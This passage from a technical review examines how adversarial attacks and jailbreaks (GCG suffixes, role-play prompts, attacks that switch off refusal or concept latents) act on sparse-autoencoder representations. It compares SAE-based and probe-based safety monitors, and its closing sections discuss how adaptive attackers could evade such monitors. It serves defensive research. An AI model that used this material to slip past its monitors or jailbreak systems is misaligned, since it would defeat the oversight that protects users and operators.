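CLIP's encoder divides an image into 49 patches, each with its own activation. An additional *CLS token* gathers information from the patches, and the classifier uses only the final state of this token. The experiment used some SAEs trained on CLS tokens and others trained on patch tokens, but Stevinson and colleagues don't specify which tokens they replaced in the accuracy test. If they replaced only the CLS token at layer 2, the 49 patch activations would still have contained the effects of the attack, and later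 layers could have copied these back into the CLS token. The near-zero accuracies at layers 2, 5 and 8 would then be weak evidence about the SAE.

Layer 11 offers a partial check on whether the attack could bypass the SAE. If the numbering starts at 0, this is the last of the encoder's twelve layers, and the patches can no longer influence the CLS token after it. Replacing only patch activations there would then have left clean accuracy at 1.00. Accuracy fell to 0.86, so the replacement must have included the CLS token, and the attack could not bypass the SAE. Even so, 89% of attacked images remained misclassified.

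But by the last layer, a successful attack has already changed the network's answer. The SAE may receive a nearly ordinary activation for the wrong class, which it can reconstruct well whatever the attack did earlier. Some of the remaining mistakes also come from the SAE itself, since it misled the classifier on 14% of clean images. The attack's survival is therefore least surprising at the last layer, the only one where bypassing the SAE seems impossible. The experiment gives some evidence against the idea that attacks work only through the reconstruction error, but replacing all 50 tokens at an early layer would have given much stronger evidence.

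### Text attacks that usually don't

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted SAEs into language models and got nearly the opposite result. They studied *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Their main attack, *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), appends 20 tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps them to make compliance more likely. On Gemma 2 9B without an SAE, these suffixes worked for 77.3% of about 218 requests. The table shows success rates, in per cent, when they inserted an SAE only while finding the suffix or only while testing it.

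| Use of the SAE | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix found without the SAE, tested with it | 0.9 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 8.1 | 51.4 |
| Suffix found with the SAE, tested without it | 13.4 | 15.3 | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.2 |

Most attacks seem to have depended on the reconstruction error, since deleting it stopped them (first row). Allowing more active latents made some of the attacks work again. At layer 20, the attack success rate rose from 0.9% with an average of 11 active latents to 21.2% with 310.

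However, GCG suffixes often transfer poorly between models. When Saiyed and colleagues tested suffixes from one ordinary model on another, the median success rate was only 8.75%. Inserting an SAE may similarly change the model just enough that a suffix tuned to the original no longer works, in which case the contents of the error would hardly matter.

The layer 5 result also doesn't fit the idea that the SAE simply filters out the attack. With the SAE at that layer, the model complied with 12.2% of harmful requests without a suffix, but only 0.9% of those with one. Filtering out the suffix's effect should have brought the rate back to about 12.2%. Perhaps the SAE reconstructs the suffix's strange tokens so badly that the model can't produce a useful answer, harmful or not. One could test between these explanations by replacing the SAE's error with an unrelated one of the same length, as in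 the earlier dispute about GPT-2.

The second row is easier to interpret. When an SAE is in place during the search, later layers receive only its reconstruction, so a successful suffix has to act through the latents. Many of these suffixes also worked on the unmodified model. On 50 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, extending the search from 500 to 1,500 steps raised their success rate without the SAE from 24% to 64%. So an optimiser can find attacks that the dictionary can express when the search is limited to them, but they seem harder to find. Across six models, the median success rate was 19% when both the search and the test used the SAE, compared with 55% when neither did.

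### Which latents come on under attack

In ResNet18, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many latents as clean images at the last stage, as the section on toy models described. Gorton and Lewis also counted latents at the network's first convolution, which comes before its four stages. Clean images activated 36 latents there on average, PGD images 40, and images attacked with a single gradient step 46. But at the third stage, PGD images activated more latents than single-step images, 101 compared with 75, while clean images activated 73.

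A single-step attack usually changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, which may affect early layers much as strong noise does. PGD refines its changes over several steps, and later layers amplify them. If so, the early counts mainly reflect how noisy an image is, while the later ones reflect how much the attack has changed the network's interpretation of it. Gorton and Lewis don't report reconstruction error for the attacked images, so it's unclear whether the extra latents capture most of the attack or accompany a large error.

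Unlike the ResNet18 counts, the CLIP experiment includes a noise control. Stevinson and colleagues counted latents above thresholds of 0.1 and 0.001 in clean, attacked and noisy images. They also measured how much the active latents of an attacked or noisy image overlapped with those of the original. They present these comparisons only as plots and draw no firm conclusion about whether attacks change the latents more than noise does.

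In language models, different attacks tend to activate some of the same latents. Saiyed and colleagues listed the most active latents for each attack suffix and compared the lists using the *Jaccard index*, the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries in both. The index averaged 0.36 between suffixes from different models and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. Two lists of 50 latents would share about 26 entries at 0.36 and about 8 at 0.09.

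Attacks that stayed entirely in the reconstruction error wouldn't leave a recurring pattern like this. Saiyed and colleagues see the pattern as a shared set of features that explains why suffixes transfer between models. The same procedure produced all the suffixes, and they tend to be unnatural strings of tokens, so the pattern may also come from their similarity as text. Comparing successful suffixes with failed ones from the same search would show whether the shared latents are related to the attack's success.

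### Typos also activate more latents

Inputs can activate unusual latents even without an attack. *At the Edge of Understanding* studies this under controlled conditions, using a GPT-2 model with 25 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text was split into tokens, as it would in most language models.

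They then introduced typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing capitalisation. As the share of misspelled words increased from 0 to 100%, the number of different latents active in a passage rose almost steadily, by nearly 30% at layer 6. The figure is an average over 50 passages, each with 50 random sets of typos.

This is a count of the distinct latents active across a whole passage, not the number active on each token. It could rise because each activation takes more latents to describe, or because misspellings make the tokens differ more from one another. The paper calls the extra latents spurious, which may be true of some, but a latent that detects a capital letter in the middle of a word should fire when a typo puts one there.

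The increase was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. On a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, designed to avoid questions the model had already seen, typos in 75% of words raised the latent count by about 10% and lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%. But Llama's tokeniser often splits a misspelled word into more tokens than the correct one, and more tokens give more latents a chance to fire, so the character-level result is more convincing.

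### The energy score

The same researchers combine reconstruction error and unusual latents in a single number, which they call the *energy score*. With $p_i$ the fraction of training examples on which latent $i$ fires, and $s$ the median reconstruction error on the training data, it is

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1-p_i}{p_i} .$$

The first term rises when the SAE reconstructs an activation badly. The second adds up the active latents, giving more weight to those that rarely fire. A latent that fires on one example in ten has a weight of 2.2, and one that fires on one in a thousand has 6.9. At a strength of 2, they add 4.4 and 13.8 to the score. A latent that fires on half the examples adds nothing, and one that fires more often lowers the score.

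In the small GPT-2, the average score was 528 on clean stories and 569 when half the words contained typos. The researchers say their normalisation puts the score's two terms on a similar scale. But in the formula as written, the error term is about 1 for a typical activation, so nearly all of a score of 528 would have to come from the latents. Averaging the error differently could change this balance. Without separate figures for the two terms, it isn't clear whether typos mainly increased the error or mainly activated rare latents.

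The score also responds to harmless changes in the type of text. It averaged 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare, and the Shakespeare average was higher than the average for stories with typos in half the words. A high score therefore shows that a text is unlike the training data, but not that someone has tampered with it. Tampering can also leave the score low, because an attack that replaced one common latent with an equally common one, with little error, would hardly change it, even if the new latent's label was misleading.

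The *Mahalanobis distance* is a simpler measure of unfamiliarity that requires no dictionary. It measures how far an activation is from the average, counting a given distance as larger in directions where normal activations vary little. With typos in 20% of words, its correlation with the energy score was −0.07, which suggests that the dictionary adds information when corruption is mild. The correlation rose to 0.66 with typos in 80% of words.

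The energy score was slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance at telling clean text from corrupted text. Given a random passage of each kind, it ranked the corrupted one as less familiar 81.5% of the time at the lower typo rate, compared with 76.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. At the higher rate, the figures were 99.9% and 98.2%. Most of what the energy score detects here can therefore be detected without an SAE.

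The energy score doesn't seem to depend much on the dictionary used. The researchers repeated the experiments with SAEs trained from three other random starting points and got nearly identical results, even though individual latents often differ between such runs. They also used the score to choose fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the small model on passages scoring above the 70th percentile reduced its final loss on misspelled text by over 3% compared with fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring tenth.

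### Successful and failed jailbreaks

*At the Edge of Understanding* also tests jailbreaks written in ordinary language, which often ask a model to play a role or write fiction. The researchers gave 9,938 of them to Llama 3.1 8B, and a second language model judged that 4,571 (46%) succeeded. Comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones is more informative than comparing jailbreaks with harmless prompts, because the prompts in both groups are then adversarial.

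The researchers examined the layer 19 activation at each prompt's last token, just before the model starts to answer. They selected the 100 latents, out of 65,536 in an SAE, whose activity correlated most strongly with jailbreak success. On average, 10.2 of these were active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in failed ones.

They don't report testing the selected latents on new prompts, so selection probably inflates the difference. By a rough calculation, if no latent had any real connection with success, the 100 highest correlations among 65,536 latents would still average about 0.03 over this many prompts. For latents that fire as often as these, that correlation would produce a gap of up to about 1.7 active latents between the two groups. The actual gap was 4.9, so chance probably explains only part of it.

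The researchers had picked latents that accompany success, so the gap was bound to run in this direction. Other latents may accompany failure just as strongly. The total number of active latents involves no such selection, so it is better evidence that successful jailbreaks have longer descriptions. Successful jailbreaks had modestly higher totals. A classifier that used only the count of additional active latents identified 67.8% of prompts correctly, compared with 54% for always guessing "failed".

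The researchers argue that the extra latents distract the model from the harmful request. But a fiction latent that fires on a request for a short story describes the prompt correctly. Other latents may result from the jailbreak's success rather than cause it, because at the last token the model may already represent that it is about to comply. The experiment therefore supports the claim that successful jailbreaks have somewhat longer descriptions, but it doesn't establish that the extra latents have misleading labels. Separate figures for reconstruction error would show whether successful jailbreaks also leave more of the activation unexplained.

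### Retraining a model to match the latents of failed attacks

If these latents help jailbreaks succeed, changing them should make the model more resistant. To test this, the researchers averaged each latent's strength at the last token of failed jailbreaks. They then trained small additions to the attention weights before layer 19 so that successful jailbreaks would produce latents closer to that average. On 1,988 prompts not used in training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU dropped by 0.09 percentage points, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful fell from 3.5% to 3.0%.

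This is a large effect on held-out prompts, so the latents contain something that training can use. It doesn't show that the extra latents caused the jailbreaks. The model refuses failed jailbreaks, so their average probably includes whatever represents an upcoming refusal. Training the model to reach that state would make it refuse more often, whichever other latents were active. Training on raw activations instead of latents might work equally well. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, and none were written to defeat the retrained model.

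A similar experiment with speech transcripts gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained Llama to produce the same latents on error-filled automatic transcripts as on clean versions of the same passages. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the error-filled transcripts, but it also rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean ones. Correcting unusual latents can't easily explain an almost equal gain on clean text, so much of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of passage.

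### Attacks that switch latents off

An attack can also work by switching off latents that would normally be active. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates latents for harmful content from latents for refusal and finds that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal latents. The suppression was stronger in Gemma than in Llama. Adversarial wording also affected the harm latents, but apparently less in Llama.

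An attack can suppress refusal latents without making the description longer or the reconstruction worse, so neither measure would necessarily reveal it. The latents' labels are still correct in one sense, because the latents are off and the model doesn't refuse. They mislead only someone who takes an inactive refusal latent to mean that the request was harmless. If the harm latents stay on, the dictionary accurately shows a jailbreak, in which the model represents the request as harmful but complies anyway.

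*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes attacks on the latents themselves. In a case study on Gemma 2 9B, researchers took sentences that strongly activated two latents with clear meanings and optimised changes to the text until the latents switched off. They report that the attacks worked very well and suggest that interpretable latents are easy targets because they respond so selectively.

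The researchers also attacked whole sets of latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In deeper layers, moving a set towards a chosen target was harder but still worked, and attacks without a target were more effective.

These attacks are the most direct evidence that optimised text can make a dictionary's labels unreliable. Unlike jailbreaks, they are optimised to change the latents rather than the model's behaviour. When an attack switches off a concept's latent, researchers need to check the model's answers as well to see whether the model still uses the concept. If it does, the dictionary has failed to detect it, but otherwise the latent correctly reflects a change in how the model interprets the text. Because the attacks change only the input, people who can't edit a model's activations could also use them.

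## Monitoring: what dictionary-based detectors can and cannot promise

Attacks that switch latents off matter most when an alarm depends on those latents. The builder of a monitor has to choose what to measure without knowing whether an attack will end up in the reconstruction error, produce a long or unusual list of latents, or produce an ordinary list with misleading labels. Most proposals use one of four designs, three of which use a dictionary.

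### Four kinds of alarm

An alarm on *named latents* goes off when any latent in a chosen set exceeds a threshold. An alarm on *reconstruction error* measures the squared length of $e(x)$. An alarm on *number or rarity* counts the active latents or, like the energy score, gives extra weight to those that rarely fire. A *linear probe* needs no dictionary and raises the alarm when its score $w \cdot x + b$ is high, where $w$ are trained weights and $b$ is an offset.

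| Alarm | Change stays in the error | Many or rare latents | Ordinary latents, misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named latents | Misses it | Catches it only if a watched latent comes on | Misses it unless a watched latent comes on |
| Reconstruction error | Catches it if the error grows enough | Catches whatever the latents fail to rebuild | Misses it |
| Number or rarity | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
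| Linear probe | Catches it if the change raises the score | Same | Same |

Named latents have a further weakness in feature splitting, since a concept can turn up in a latent that nobody put on the list.

An error alarm can miss even a perturbation that falls entirely in the reconstruction error, because that error is already large. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 1 from their mean and the SAE leaves 0.27 of this unexplained. A perturbation with a squared length of 0.05, perpendicular to the existing error, raises the squared error to 0.32. This 19% increase could easily be within the normal variation between tokens.

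However, regressions by Engels and colleagues predicted 70 to 95% of that variation. An alarm could compare each error with the size predicted for its activation, which would shrink the normal spread to between 22 and 55% of its original width. A perturbation might also shift the prediction, so this would need testing on attacked activations.

### Reading the error with a linear probe

Information missing from the latents can still be present in the activation. Take the linear error, the part of the reconstruction error that a matrix $B$ predicts from the activation, and suppose that a harmful property shows up in it along a direction $u$. Then

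$$u \cdot e(x) \approx u \cdot Bx = (B^\top u) \cdot x ,$$

so a linear probe with weights $B^\top u$ can read the property without using the SAE at all. An alarm on latents can't, unless some latent happens to carry the same information.

A perturbation $\delta$ changes a linear probe's score by exactly $w \cdot \delta$, however the SAE divides $\delta$ between latents and error. The probe therefore avoids the dictionary's blind spots, but its own is much larger. Its score doesn't change under any perturbation perpendicular to $w$, and such perturbations span 4,095 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional space. A probe works to the extent that the harmful behaviour depends on the direction $w$. It also needs labelled examples of that behaviour, whereas alarms based on error or rarity need only normal data.

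### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in user prompts. They expected a classifier built on a few latents to rely on the essential concepts, and so generalize better to unfamiliar prompts than a probe that can use every direction.

The training set contained about 4,000 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, some wrapped in jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. A second set used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises. The measure for each detector was *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

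The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training distribution and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

One control tested the dictionary more directly, using a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations, so that the probe could combine all the latents freely. This lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked wrongly rose from under 0.1% with the activations to about 5% with the reconstructions. Some of the information that identifies harmful intent was in the reconstruction error, and losing it had little effect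 on familiar prompts.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, although they found the SAE useful for cleaning data. One of the best latents for spotting harmful prompts actually detected question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing such flaws in the data probably helped the linear probe as well, so comparing the probe with the SAE slightly understates what the SAE contributed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's later move towards methods that it can check on concrete tasks.

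### Replies and further tests

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the broader conclusion, arguing that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into concepts people understand might not yield classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers should depend on few concepts, not of whether SAEs find the right ones. The objection is fair for the classifiers built on a few latents, but it doesn't explain the drop in performance on reconstructions, where the probe could use any number of latents.

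*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) accepts that SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but argues that they are strong ones for discovering unknown concepts. That would make them more useful for deciding what to monitor than for monitoring it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) is less optimistic about discovery. SAEs had looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results.

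Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, compared classifiers on SAE latents with linear probes on raw activations in four models.

| Model | Raw activations (AUROC) | SAE latents (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The gap persisted with wider SAEs, nonlinear classifiers and other layers. Rahman attributes it to the training objective, which rewards an SAE for explaining variance. A direction along which activations vary little contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the SAE can drop it even if it separates safe from unsafe prompts. This can't fully explain the Llama 3.1 figure, which is below the 0.5 that a classifier with no information would score. Giving the classifier raw activations alongside the latents recovered 88 to 106% of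 the raw probe's performance.

Rahman proposes using a raw probe to flag harmful samples and an SAE to explain the flags. In 98% of harmful samples, at least one of the ten strongest latents had a label related to safety. How much this helps a reviewer depends on how often false alarms also have such a latent. Any misleading labels would carry over into the explanation, but they would not affect which samples are flagged.

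SAEs may still help in responding to a jailbreak. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compare the latents for the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it, select those that differ reliably, and shift them while the model runs. This defence changes the model's behaviour without needing to classify prompts as attacks.

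### Detectors that see only safe data

The probes above were trained on examples of what they had to detect. A dictionary might be more useful when no such examples exist, because an alarm based on reconstruction error or unusual latents requires only a record of normal activity. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested this on six language models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*.

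Both detectors are based on the idea that similar inputs tend to share active latents. About 206,000 safe examples are sorted into clusters by their latents. The simpler detector assigns a new activation to the nearest cluster and scores it by its distance from the cluster's centre, counting only the latents that fire most often on safe data. The second detector adapts the SAE slightly to each cluster, restricts it to a learned set of latents, and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

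The table shows the percentage of unsafe examples each method caught with its threshold set to flag 5% of safe ones. The figures are averages over requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. The Mahalanobis distance uses no SAE, and neither does the Gaussian mixture, which models safe activations as a combination of several Gaussian distributions.

| Detector | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B |
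|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in SAE latents | 67.5 | 45.7 | 42.9 | 53.5 | 26.4 |
| Adapted SAE's error | 68.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 | 64.2 |
| Gaussian mixture | 66.4 | 38.1 | 63.9 | 72.5 | 62.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 45.8 | 40.9 | 45.8 | 42.1 | 64.1 |
| Linear probe, trained on unsafe data | 96.4 | 90.5 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.2 |

Averaged over these five models, the adapted SAE caught 61.5% and the Gaussian mixture 60.7%, so the dictionary did almost no better than a standard method. The linear probe caught 94.3%, but it had a large advantage because it was trained on unsafe examples. All the detectors in the table read the last token of the model's response, which is too late to stop an answer the user is already reading.

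How well a rarity alarm works depends on which latents it uses. When Chen and colleagues included every latent in the distance, AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.781 on GPT-oss and from 0.856 to 0.766 on Gemma 4, but barely changed on the other three large models. Rare latents seem to fire irregularly even on harmless text, which would make them noisy evidence. But a detector that excludes them misses an attack that shows up only in a few rare latents, unless the attack moves the activation to a different cluster.

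Unfamiliar harmless text was a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets that were new to the detectors, one of everyday situations to complete and one of requests for help. The distance detector's AUROC dropped to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. A value below 0.5 means the detector tended to give harmless examples higher suspicion scores than unsafe ones. Its false-alarm rate on harmless data was between 12 and 92%.

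Chen and colleagues fixed most of this with a small correction. Unsafe examples gathered in a few clusters and the new harmless ones in a few others, so the correction rescaled the scores cluster by cluster, using 1% of each kind of data. AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.990 for the two SAE detectors, and false alarms fell to 4.1% or less. The adapted SAE did slightly better than the supervised linear probe on all six models, the best result for a dictionary in any of these comparisons. However, the correction uses labelled unsafe data, so the detector is no longer unsupervised. The comparison is also unfair to the probe if the probe had no sample of the new harmless text. The correction would not help detect an attack that landed in a cluster with no unsafe examples.

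Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the distance detector learns the shape of the safe data from a manageable number of examples. They state that the theorem doesn't establish whether unsafe inputs lie outside that shape, since this depends on the unsafe inputs.

### Where the reconstruction error comes from matters

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher detection rates with an alarm based on reconstruction error. At each layer of a model that handles images and text, a linear probe estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. An autoencoder learns which patterns of these probabilities across layers are normal for safe inputs, and the alarm goes off when it can't reconstruct a pattern. However, this autoencoder isn't sparse, and it takes these probabilities as input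 rather than the activations themselves.

The probes' training data contained safe and unsafe questions but no jailbreaks. On five kinds of attack, two of which optimise the pixels of an image, the detector's average AUROC was 0.9999 for each of three models. With a threshold that flagged 1% of safe inputs, it caught at least 99.8% of the attacks of each kind. The best earlier method caught between 50 and 85% on average, depending on the model.

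When Liang and colleagues fed the autoencoder raw activations instead of safety probabilities, AUROC fell to between 0.151 and 0.483, and attacked inputs became easier to reconstruct than safe ones. The 320 training examples may have been too few to train an autoencoder well on raw activations. But the result suggests that detection relied mostly on the probes, and that a large reconstruction error means little unless the reconstructed quantity is related to safety.

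This detector also raised false alarms on unfamiliar harmless data. On a second set of safe inputs, average AUROC fell only to between 0.968 and 0.982, but in all three models the average error on these inputs was above the alarm threshold that Liang and colleagues had chosen for practical use. Given the largest errors they report, at least 5 to 8% of the inputs must have set off the alarm, and the true share is probably much higher.

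### Base rates

False alarms matter so much because nearly everything a monitor processes is harmless. Suppose a monitor flags every token that scores above the 99th percentile for ordinary text. It then flags 10,000 of every million ordinary tokens. If an attack alters another 100 tokens and the monitor flags 90 of them, fewer than 1% of the flagged tokens (90 of 10,090) were altered.

A detector that falsely flags 1% of ordinary tokens can flag a much larger share of passages. If false alarms were independent, 99.3% of ordinary 500-token passages would contain at least one. Flagging only 1% of these passages would then require a threshold that flags about 20 ordinary tokens per million instead of 10,000. In practice false alarms cluster, so the 1% token rate would flag fewer than 99.3% of passages.

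The same arithmetic applies to the detection rates above. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are unsafe. At a 5% false alarm rate, the adapted SAE on Llama 3 8B would catch 45 of them and the linear probe 90, but each would also raise about 5,000 false alarms. Even for the probe, more than 98% of alarms would be false. AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over all thresholds, including many that are impractical.

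A second check on the flagged cases helps a great deal. If it confirms all 90 real alarms in the token example and 1% of the false ones, 190 alarms remain, and nearly half are real. This assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### What AI companies use

Google DeepMind combines detectors in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe's score decides a case when it is very low or very high, and a language model judges the cases in between. With 8% of cases sent to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

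Long prompts were the main difficulty. A probe scores each token, and these scores must be combined into one score for the prompt. Suppose that 20 harmful tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), linear probes that averaged scores this way missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

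Taking the highest token score instead gives 5, but then a single odd token anywhere in the prompt can cause a false alarm. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, with some tokens weighted more than others. If we ignore the weights, an isolated token at 5 among neighbours at −1 gives only −0.4, while the 20 harmful tokens still give 5 if they are consecutive.

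Reflection AI monitors its model Beam with a small recurrent network of about 350,000 parameters, which reads activations at every token and keeps a memory of the conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) reports that the network caught 93.1% of the harmful segments in test sessions, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. The network's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. Because a session can be very long, this is a far stricter limit than flagging at most 5% of tokens.

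The comparison probably makes the probe look somewhat better than it is. A language model labelled the segments and left out those on which its reasoning led to conflicting answers, so the test lacks the hardest cases. The same procedure labelled the probe's training data, so the probe may have learned to match how that model labels borderline requests.

Both companies' monitors read activations directly, without an SAE. This fits the experimental results and saves the compute needed to run a large dictionary on every token.

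### Certifying a dictionary

Someone who still wants to monitor through a dictionary might ask for a guarantee that it preserves what the model uses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a certificate of this kind. They replace a layer's activations with SAE reconstructions and use the resulting model to bound the original model's average loss:

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta .$$

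Here $R(M)$ is the original model's average loss in predicting text. $R(h_G)$ is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only the pool $G$ of latents that appeared in a calibration sample. The term $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss that reconstruction causes with all latents available, and $\eta$ is the share of new inputs that need a latent outside the pool. On those inputs the loss can change by at most $\Delta$, which is about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. The full version adds terms for sampling error.

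At layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, totaling 7.17. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 short passages raises the bound to 7.92 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a bound as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. This layer passes easily, but the standard is lenient. When the model ran on reconstructions at this layer, its most likely next token matched the original model's only 67% of the time.

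Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 can't pass with any amount of data, because their three terms already add up to between 17.05 and 26.29 bits. The set-up may be part of the reason. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 latents per token to compare models, but the SAE they used for Llama was designed for 192, and they found that allowing more latents generally made certification easier. In GPT-2 Small, the quality of the bound hardly depended on the layer.

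In tests on corrupted text, the certificates remained informative when random tokens replaced 15% of the text but not when the whole text was random. The second result is weak evidence about the SAE, because no model can beat uniform guessing on uniformly random tokens, so the bound would fail even with perfect reconstruction.

The more serious limit for a monitor is that the certificate covers only an average over inputs drawn at random from a fixed source. If one input in 10,000 distorts the model's predictions by the full 17 bits, it adds 0.0017 bits to the average, which the certificate could never detect, but an attacker would look for such an input and send it every time.

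### When attackers respond to the monitor

Detection rates also depend on where the inputs come from. A detector may catch 93% of a collection of attacks because nobody who wrote them was trying to avoid it. Repeated attempts help an attacker even without a clever search. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of going unnoticed, at least one of ten would get through 52% of the time. But failed attempts set off alarms, so a company that tracks alarms by user could close the account before one gets through. This doesn't protect against attackers who can practise on their own copy of the model and monitor.

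An optimiser depends far less on chance, because it uses each attempt to improve the next. The attacks it finds may look nothing like those in the test collection, so the 93% is not even a rough estimate of how often the detector would catch them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their own detector has this limitation. The attacks they tested aim mainly at the model's output and leave traces of the unsafe request in its middle layers, but an attack that also targeted those layers might not leave such traces.

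Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that outside testers had adapted to Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. But attackers can't react to the probe in a replay, so the result shows how well the probe catches strong attacks on the model. The result could be quite different if the probe were in place while attackers searched for attacks.

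Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The evidence is more encouraging for another classifier system published in January 2026. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that over 1,700 hours of attempts to break it produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests. A monitor can therefore make attacks harder even if it can still be evaded. For dictionaries in particular, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* found that very small changes to an input can manipulate an SAE's readings, in most cases without notably affecting the model's own activations.

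Combining alarms should help, because an attacker who has to keep the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and a probe's score all within normal limits has fewer perturbations to choose from. But we can't infer how many fewer from the number of alarms. Holding a linear probe's score fixed removes only one dimension out of thousands. Limits on error and latent count exclude a much larger region, but most of the perturbations in it may never have worked as attacks. The remaining perturbations include those that switch on ordinary latents with misleading labels.

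The reduction therefore has to be measured. The jailbreak experiments by Saiyed and colleagues give a partial idea of its size. Attacks that had to work through an SAE's reconstruction, a stricter condition than requiring a normal error, succeeded about a third as often as unrestricted ones. A proper test of a monitor would run the same search with and without the monitor's conditions, at several levels of effort, and report how often those conditions cause false alarms for ordinary users. If the success rate keeps rising with effort, the monitor has made attacks harder but has not ruled them out.
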